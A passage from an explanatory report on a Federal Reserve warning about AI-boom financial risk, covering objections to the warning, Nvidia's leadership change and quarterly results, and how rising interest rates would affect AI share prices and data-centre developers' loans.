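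The most specific objections came from outside the technology companies. Furman calculated that the end of the boom would slow growth without causing a recession, Leung disputed the description of future purchases as hidden debt, and Crosman reported experts' doubts about agent-driven bank runs. These objections address separate parts of the warning, so someone could accept one and reject the others. For example, a bank run caused by AI agents would not require any data-centre loans to fail.

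Several banks had already barred outside AI agents from moving customers' money in October, before Barr spoke. Senator Warren had asked about private equity's ownership of life insurers in September, before the Fed's report.

President Trump's influence is easiest to see in the Fed's language. Both the report and Warsh's speech called AI "super intelligence", the president's preferred term, which an executive order requires federal agencies to use.

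### What happened after 28 October

Nvidia's change of leadership was the most visible event that the report could not take into account. On 12 November Jensen Huang resigned as president, chief executive and board member, and Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive. This did not change Nvidia's existing guarantees, which are contracts that bind the company regardless of who runs it.

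New deals are less certain. Nvidia has helped weaker companies borrow by investing in its customers and guaranteeing their rent, and a new permanent chief executive might offer less support. That would reduce the risk to Nvidia's shareholders but could leave some developers unable to finance their next project. Kress had publicly defended these investments, so an abrupt change seemed unlikely while she was in charge.

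Nvidia reported its quarterly results five days after Huang left. Revenue was $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier, and net income was $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). At that rate, Nvidia would earn as much as its $118 billion in guarantees in less than six months. But the quarter ended on 25 October, so the results could not show whether the resignation had affected sales.

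Nvidia's results were the opposite of the disappointment in the Board's scenario, at least for the main supplier of chips. Data centres provided about 93 percent of its revenue, which shows that companies were still buying equipment very quickly. But those purchases are an expense for Nvidia's customers, so strong chip sales are not evidence against Bowman's point that AI companies earn too little to cover their expenses. The purchases could even make the problem worse if the new chips stood idle.

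Share prices had fallen somewhat by late November. According to Reuters, the Bank of England still considered them "stretched" on some measures. The Bank linked price swings to uncertainty about how fast companies would build data centres and how much they would profit from them. Huang's resignation, higher inflation and warnings from three central banks also came in November, so the falls don't clearly show how investors reacted to the Fed's report.

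The news about inflation may matter more for AI borrowers than the change at Nvidia. Figures published on 10 November showed that US inflation accelerated in October, and many Fed officials then signalled support for raising interest rates, possibly at the meeting on 8–9 December. 信報財經新聞 reported that Bowman hinted she might vote for an increase. Nearly half of the surveyed contacts had named higher long-term interest rates as a risk before these figures came out.

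Higher rates could lower AI share prices even if profits met every forecast. Take the earlier example of a $100 share with expected earnings of $4, a real bond yield of 2 percent and an equity premium of 2 percentage points. If the real bond yield rises to 2.25 percent and investors still want the same premium, the earnings yield has to rise to 4.25 percent:

$4 ÷ 0.0425 ≈ $94

The share loses about 6 percent of its value without any bad news about AI. A Fed rate increase could have a smaller effect, because the Fed sets short-term rates and long-term yields do not always follow.

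The change would affect developers more directly. On an $8 billion loan, an extra quarter of a percentage point in interest costs $20 million a year. A developer with a fixed-rate loan would not pay this until it needed a new loan, but one with a floating-rate construction loan would start paying within months, often before its building had earned any rent.
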